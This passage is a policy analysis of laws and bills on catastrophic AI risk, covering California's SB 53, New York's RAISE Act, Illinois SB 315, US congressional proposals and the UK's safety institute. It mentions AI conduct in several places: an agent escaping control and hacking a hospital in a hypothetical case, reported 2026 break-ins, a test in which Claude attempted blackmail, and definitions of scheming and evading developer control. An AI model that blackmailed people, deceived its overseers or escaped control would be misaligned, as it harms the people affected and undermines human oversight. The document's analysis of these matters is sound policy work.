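Newsom then commissioned a report, published in June 2025, from a working group led by Li, who had opposed SB 1047, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. It recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, and cited as a warning the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about lung cancer. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also quotes the group's advice against thresholds based on a company's size. The group gave the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential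 model.

Wiener used much of this advice in SB 53. Under the enacted text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

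- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Loss of control became a separate cause of catastrophe. The drafters excluded information people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices. They also dropped SB 1047's open-ended clause on comparable harms.

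The threshold for deaths and injuries, by contrast, fell to 50 people from 100 in a July 2025 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed. Fifty is low by the standards of writers on existential risk, and the collapse of a single large building could kill or injure that many people. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare California's definition with the most severe tier of China's plan for natural disasters and find the two consistent.

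The duties shrank much more than the definition did. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no oversight board. To meet opponents' concerns, the sponsors also removed independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must still publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of risks from their internal use of models.

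Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework breaks the law, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes a justification. Anthropic supported the bill largely because of this approach. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, it said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and acknowledged that the requirements matched what it and several rivals already did.

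Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill now covered too few companies. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The groups correctly noted that the governor's experts had warned against this kind of threshold, but following that advice would have put heavier duties on the small companies that opponents of SB 1047 wanted to protect. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's technology department to review the thresholds every year. Until lawmakers change the compute threshold, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is outside the definition, however capable it is.

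### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. It was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explained, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. It was narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

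Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and lawmakers then replaced much of it with California's text. They introduced the amending bill the day before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments removed the release ban but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and charges large developers for its running costs.

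Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. Illinois also requires the annual independent audit that California had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

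| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
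| What counts as catastrophe | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, $500 million of damage; comparable harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident with a listed cause | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Main duty | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk, annual audit | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | As in SB 53, plus a statement filed with the state every two years | As in SB 53, plus an annual audit and a yearly statement |
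| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A definition of catastrophe can also protect companies. In February 2026 the Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced a different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms" they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

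### One escaped agent under each law

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that improves a model through trial and reward. All three laws count both stages. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the company is a large frontier developer.

At noon on Monday 1 March 2027 its staff discover that an agent under test has got out through a badly configured connection, much as several did in the summer of 2026. It has broken into a hospital's network and copied passwords. The hospital spends $3 million on repairs, and nobody is hurt. SB 53 requires a report only if the event fits one of four descriptions:

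- Somebody gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. Here the agent broke into the hospital, and nobody touched the weights.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The damage is $3 million, far below $1 billion.
- Loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The agent was arguably out of control, but it injured nobody.
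- The model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent used an open connection and hid nothing.

The company doesn't have to report to California, or to New York and Illinois, which use the same four descriptions. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours if training cost more than $100 million. It covered models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of technical controls, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. New York's original act also counted escaped model weights and failed controls, according to the National Law Review.

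If the break-in disables equipment and injures one patient, it probably counts as loss of control causing bodily injury. The company must then report it to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the agent still threatens patients, the company has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have to make the same reports, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large developers.

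Even this case could be disputed, because none of the three laws defines loss of control. The company could argue that its staff switched off the agent as soon as they noticed and so never lost control in the strict sense. Stix and colleagues warn that the lack of a definition may also make people miss early warning signs.

A high threshold for catastrophe makes sense for preparation, since companies should plan for the worst. It suits reporting less well, because regulators in fields such as aviation learn much from near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that SB 53 does not require companies to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. This was partly deliberate. The Assembly committee's staff listed limiting some incident categories to actual harm among the changes that met opponents'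 concerns. The state might still learn of a near miss through the confidential summaries of internal risk, but only if the company included it.

### Bias in other statutes

Colorado's legislature passed a different kind of AI law in May 2024, while California was still considering SB 1047. It deals with discrimination in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It has no compute threshold and no minimum level of harm, so discrimination against a single job applicant is enough. Developers and users of AI systems involved in these decisions must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most users must also assess their systems' effects and offer people a way to appeal. A developer that learns its system has discriminated must tell the attorney general within 90 days. Colorado's law would not cover the invented company's escaped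 agent, nor would SB 53 cover a biased hiring tool.

The three states with catastrophe laws also dealt with bias separately. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to cover employers' discriminatory use of AI. New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and California's civil rights regulator has its own rules on automated hiring. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in California in 2025. But of the thousands of state AI bills, only a handful each session concern catastrophic harm, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

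The separation did not mean that bias was considered less real. In their analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee's staff listed bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI had already caused, and called loss of control less established. But the working group's test of marginal risk gives more weight to new dangers than to familiar ones. Employers discriminated long before language models existed, so bias ranks low on that test, as it did on the similar one in the EU's code. The two subjects also involve different companies and agencies. California sends incident reports about frontier models to its emergency services office, which has no particular expertise in hiring.

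### Did the focus on catastrophe make the laws passable?

These laws may have passed because their sponsors confined them to catastrophe. A narrow subject affects few companies and does not require legislators to agree on what counts as discrimination. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. The Illinois bill passed by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to anintent (2026), a website that credits NBC News for the figures. AB 2930, a California bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, died without a final vote in August 2024, as the legislature was passing SB 1047.

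SB 1047 is the main evidence against this view. Wiener had limited that bill to catastrophe too, yet Newsom vetoed it, partly because it ignored whether an AI system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Colorado's law also shows that a bill on bias could pass in the same year, although the state's legislature later postponed its start date from February to June 2026.

The duties changed far more than the subject between California's vetoed bill and the one that was signed. Similarly, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but the final law left it out. The focus on catastrophe probably helped the bills pass the legislatures, but lighter duties seem to have mattered more to the governors.

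Illinois complicates this explanation, since its legislators passed an audit requirement almost unanimously eight months after California's legislators had dropped one. Passing it may have been easier because the largest companies already had to meet the rest of the rules in California. The incidents of summer 2026 cannot explain the vote, because OpenAI first disclosed its break-in two weeks after Pritzker signed. The sample is also small, with only three states, all of which have Democratic governors.

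All three states' laws now define catastrophic risk numerically and name loss of control as a cause. But the laws mainly require developers to disclose and report, and Congress could still override them. Other statutes and regulations, some older than the AI laws, cover bias and privacy. Concerns about competitiveness contributed to the veto of SB 1047, and concern for smaller companies helped limit the strictest duties in the later laws to the largest developers.

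## Rivalry with China as an argument: the US Congress since 2025

Congress can override the state laws on catastrophic risk, and since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried several times to do so. They have mainly argued that the United States is in a race with China and that fifty sets of AI rules would hold it back. Other members of Congress, from both parties, cite the same rivalry as a reason for Congress to address catastrophic risk, arguing that any country might build a system that nobody can control.

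### A change of president

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government their safety test results, and directed agencies to act on discrimination and privacy. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed an order making it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the aim since then as winning the AI race, particularly against China, by removing regulation that officials consider burdensome.

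Some concern about catastrophe survived the change. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, opened by describing a race for global dominance, but it also recommended testing the most capable models for national security risks and funding research on controlling AI. Concern about bias lost more ground, and the plan recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk. Officials who saw AI as a contest with enemies had much more reason to worry about chemical weapons than about biased hiring software.

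### The moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but every clause must be mainly about money. Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore linked the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so that states regulating AI would lose funds.

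The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, first accepted this arrangement and then reopened the question. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the parliamentarian seemed to want it made clear that states would risk only their share of a new $500 million, not of the whole $42.5 billion programme. California and New York might have decided that regulating AI was worth losing their share of the smaller sum.

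The most damaging opposition came from Cruz's own party. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, attacked the moratorium in the *Washington Post*, and Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to remove it. Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for children and artists, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause, and Cruz voted with the majority. The Republican opponents had talked mostly about children, musicians and states' rights, and few had mentioned catastrophe, but the vote left California free to adopt SB 53 in September.

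Trump tried again in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill but gave up in December. Thune called the measure "controversial" and thought both sides were "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

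On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He told White House advisers to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He also set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and again threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. The order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in particular, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers. But a president can't cancel a state law by order. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations and urged it to override the conflicting state laws.

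### The case for one light federal rule

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a language model is the same product in Texas and in New York, so one strict state can in practice set the rules for the whole country. They add that companies must pay lawyers to comply with every state's version, which is hardest on small companies. Cruz calls the result a chaotic patchwork. Trump's order asked for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House task force on AI, wants "clear rules of the road" that keep the United States "the global leader in AI". The supporters' last argument is that Chinese companies catch up while American companies spend time on compliance, and that the country that leads will set the standards for everyone else.

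The first part of this argument is sound, and the US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states for much the same reason. The complaint about a patchwork is much weaker for the three state laws on catastrophic AI risk, which share most of their wording and exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. State laws on hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes vary far more.

The argument about China depends on how much a rule would slow American companies, and a duty to publish a safety framework probably slows them very little. The administration was also inconsistent about the race. On 8 December 2025, three days before signing the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Computing power is likely to matter more for keeping a lead than California's reporting rules, though defenders of the sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent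 on American technology.

Some developers accepted the need for a national rule but wanted it to impose requirements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ten-year moratorium "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Supporters of pre-emption usually argued for a rule that was both national and light, although a national rule could also be strict.

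### The hearing on China, June 2025

Six days before the Senate's vote, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its purpose was to examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes", according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, eight from each party.

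The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall described two races. He thought the United States should try to win the first, the familiar contest for wealth, weapons and influence. The second is the race to superintelligence, and he doubted that any country could be sure of controlling what it built. He therefore wanted Washington to compete with China in general but hold narrow talks with it about certain risks and ways to verify an agreement.

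Several members took up the second race. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark replied that tests could catch such behaviour, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do AI research. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a bill to bar the release of any advanced system, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

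Johnson also asked whether safety and speed conflict. Clark compared AI to cars, whose makers sold more of them after adding seat belts and airbags. Mahnken answered that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down and that China was having no parallel conversation. China's leaders had by then made public statements about AI safety. Clark's comparison works for faults that annoy customers, since a company with an unreliable model loses business, but it works less well for dangers to other people, because a customer gains nothing directly when a model refuses to help somebody else with a pathogen.

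Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, raised the patchwork of state laws. Clark agreed that the country needed a federal framework but warned that blocking state laws without one would leave a vacuum.

Most of the hearing was still about beating China. thezvi complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that much of the talk assumed that winning was what mattered, and that Clark kept pulling back from the most alarming points. Even so, the rivalry gave Republicans a way to discuss loss of control in a committee devoted to national security. Members brought up uncontrollable machines themselves, which witnesses had usually done at the Senate hearings of 2023.

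### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (full text in AGORA, 2025). The bill went further than the licensing framework of Mitt Romney's group, which had left out loss of control. It would create a programme in the Energy Department, which already looks after nuclear weapons, to run classified tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, "scheming" (a system's attempts to deceive its operators), and serious erosion of civil liberties or healthy labour markets.

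The senators' bill also covers superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can run autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The Energy Department would have to give Congress options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. Few bills in any of the five systems have dealt so directly with the dangers that AI researchers such as Bengio describe.

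The bill's enforcement is narrower than its definitions, because it would require developers to take part in the programme but set no standard for their models to pass. Developers would have to join before releasing a covered model, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, but a developer that took part could release its model even after a very poor report. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted evidence before permanent rules, so the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

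The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after that. Baumgartner and Jones's point about venues applies here, because Hawley and Blumenthal had gathered testimony in their own subcommittee, while Cruz, the leading advocate of lighter rules, had the power to schedule their bill.

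### The Great American AI Act

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at hacking. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed to join him and wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and given the largest developers new federal duties.

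Trahan and Obernolte offered supporters of pre-emption a single national rule in exchange for a federal law on catastrophic risk, which supporters of safety wanted. Many supporters of safety thought they would give up too much, because the draft blocked a wide range of state laws. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, as Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported. The White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

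The sponsors split their plan and, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, introduced the part about the most capable models as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows how much the pre-emption clause had shrunk. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still have regulated how businesses use AI, protected minors and enforced their general laws. California, New York and Illinois could not have gone further on catastrophic risk, while a law such as Colorado's on discrimination would have largely survived. The White House had wanted nearly the opposite, since Trump's order had attacked Colorado by name.

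The sponsors used the rivalry to argue for the new duties. Obernolte promised that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country in the lead. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's break-in and said innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

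The July bill borrowed most of California's definition of catastrophe but changed the rule on reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, counts any "loss of control" of a covered model, or theft of a model's weights, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anybody is hurt. The company in the hospital example would therefore probably have had to report its escaped agent to the federal government, though this bill doesn't define loss of control either. The bill would also have let the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so officials could not have added smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

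### Approval without a law

While Congress negotiated, the administration began restricting some models itself. In early June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit new frontier models for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration allowed a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that government approval had become the practice. The Commerce Department had also restricted access to two Anthropic models under export-control law, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Congress had written those controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, but officials were now using them on an American company because its product was dangerous.

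Companies and the public knew little about the standard the government applied. The White House shared its review framework with a few companies in August but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates on the left and the right asked for its release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, as LaCasse reported.

Trump's statements changed with the audience. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, and two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". By December the new force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month,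 according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The administration had acted on catastrophic risk despite the rivalry with China, but the rivalry favoured informal measures, which officials can relax whenever they think China is catching up.

### After the break-ins

Members of Congress introduced or promised a rush of bills after the disclosures. Ted Lieu and Moran, who had asked about self-improving AI at the China hearing, proposed a bill that would make a kill switch compulsory and require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the evidence. Senator John Kennedy, who had asked in 2023 about a "berserk wing" of the AI community, planned a kill-switch bill in September. Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how much AI systems contribute to developing their successors. Rep.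 Whitesides's office presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for help slowing that process if necessary.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, made the most far-reaching proposal. He held a panel on AI in April and announced in September that he would seek a pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Greg Casar, who had led the House letter asking for the companies' heads to testify, agreed to sponsor it. Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

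Sanders answered the argument from rivalry by proposing that Washington work with other governments to prevent superintelligence everywhere. If China stopped as well, the United States would lose no ground by stopping. The proposal's weakness is verification. Governments can find large data centres, but nobody has shown that they could reliably detect a secret training run spread over many smaller sites, or a discovery that makes large data centres unnecessary. Sceptics of the ban can reasonably fear that a country that cheated would gain the most. Its supporters can reply that nobody can win a race to build something uncontrollable, as Beall argued in 2025.

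A narrower deal seemed possible for a few weeks. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that the companies' race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. People close to the talks told Semafor that they were the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterm elections in November. OpenAI emailed congressional offices to ask for a safety law. Joining the talks was a change for Cruz, who had spent the previous year trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

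On 15 September, none of the bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley had a date for a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 the year before, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

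### The three proposals of December 2026

By 4 December the debate centred on three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though the two were still talking. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft.

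| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for government control | A finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | A developer's plan to release an advanced model | A developer's plan to use a frontier model internally or release it |
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
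| Binding federal safety standards | No | Release requires approval | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | Temporary emergency orders (July text) | Refusal of approval | Refusal of release, and emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before or apart from any public release, so a rule that only required approval for release would not by itself have stopped them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its sale. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. But officials would first have to know about the danger, and only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in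 AI spending over three years would have needed continuous assessment by an independent organisation.

The July text also defined a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a more dangerous model by pointing to larger benefits, plausibly including the country's lead over China.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. CAISI could also require limits on how fast a developer's models improve and order the developer to keep people meaningfully involved, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This provision is the most vulnerable to the argument from rivalry, because it would let officials deliberately slow American companies while Chinese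 ones carried on. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if it passed on 1 January 2027, it would do little before the summer of 2028.

The leading proposals changed most in how they treated state laws. In eighteen months they went from a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws to a three-year ban, then to a block on new state rules about catastrophe, and finally to no block on stronger state rules. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, also wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

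None of the three bills is law, and none is likely to become law in its present form. They expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats take control then, which should help the bills in committee, but they will still need Republican support because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto.

### Privacy and bias bills

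Federal bills on discrimination made even less progress. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in December 2025. It would require companies to test for discrimination in algorithms used for decisions such as hiring and housing. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as pending in August 2026. House Republicans formed a working group in February 2025 to write a general privacy law, but Congress hasn't passed one.

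Congress did act on sexual deepfakes. Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images without consent in May 2025, and in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue the people responsible. The victims were easy to identify, and the rules put little burden on the leading AI companies, so opponents could hardly claim that the rules would help China.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk, but members of both parties were openly discussing loss of control, and the main bills would let the government block dangerous models. General bills on bias and privacy had stalled, and the administration had treated rules against discrimination as a burden. Opponents of the state laws had failed to remove them by appealing to competitiveness, and sponsors of federal safety bills had begun to use the same argument.

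## An expert institute in place of a law: the United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government did more than any other to put catastrophic AI risk on the international agenda. Three years later Parliament had still passed no law regulating the developers of the most capable models. Successive governments assigned the subject to an institute that tests models with the companies' consent, and when MPs and peers asked for a law, ministers often answered by praising the institute.

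### From the white paper to the institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a document that sets out policy before any legislation. The government proposed no new AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Like the EU's 2021 proposal, the plan covered uses of AI, so no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models as such. Ministers treated existential risk as unlikely and left officials to monitor it.

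Sunak's emphasis changed within weeks. In April he announced a £100 million taskforce on general-purpose models. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street afterwards listed existential threats among the dangers they had discussed. He then put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an article urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

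On 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak warned in a speech that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also promised not to rush to regulate, and asked how anybody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work.

This argument has some merit. The EU's negotiators had to choose a compute threshold in a few weeks without knowing much about what models above or below it could do, and an expert body might have helped them. But the argument could justify waiting indefinitely, because researchers don't fully understand the newest models and companies keep releasing newer ones. A government that waits for more understanding before legislating therefore needs to say how much would be enough.

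Ministers eventually said they would legislate if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and they had found targeted remedies, if they doubted that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin likened this reply to "mañana".

### Two committees, two complaints

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for a law in August 2023. Its interim report listed twelve challenges for AI governance, starting with bias and privacy and ending with existential risk. Members wanted a "tightly-focused" AI bill that autumn because they feared that the EU and the United States would otherwise set the standards that British companies had to follow. That bill would mostly have put the white paper's principles into statute, so it would have done little about dangerous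 models.

Members of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had also begun to doubt the voluntary arrangements by the time it published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), six days after Sunak called a general election. AI companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons. It also called the £10 million promised to regulators "clearly insufficient".

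The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained in February 2024 that ministers paid too much attention to safety and took a narrow view of it. It wanted the government to do more to help British companies benefit from language models. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the criticism surprised industry observers, who regarded the government as relatively hands-off. There were no rules on language models to relax, so the committee was criticising where ministers directed their attention and money.

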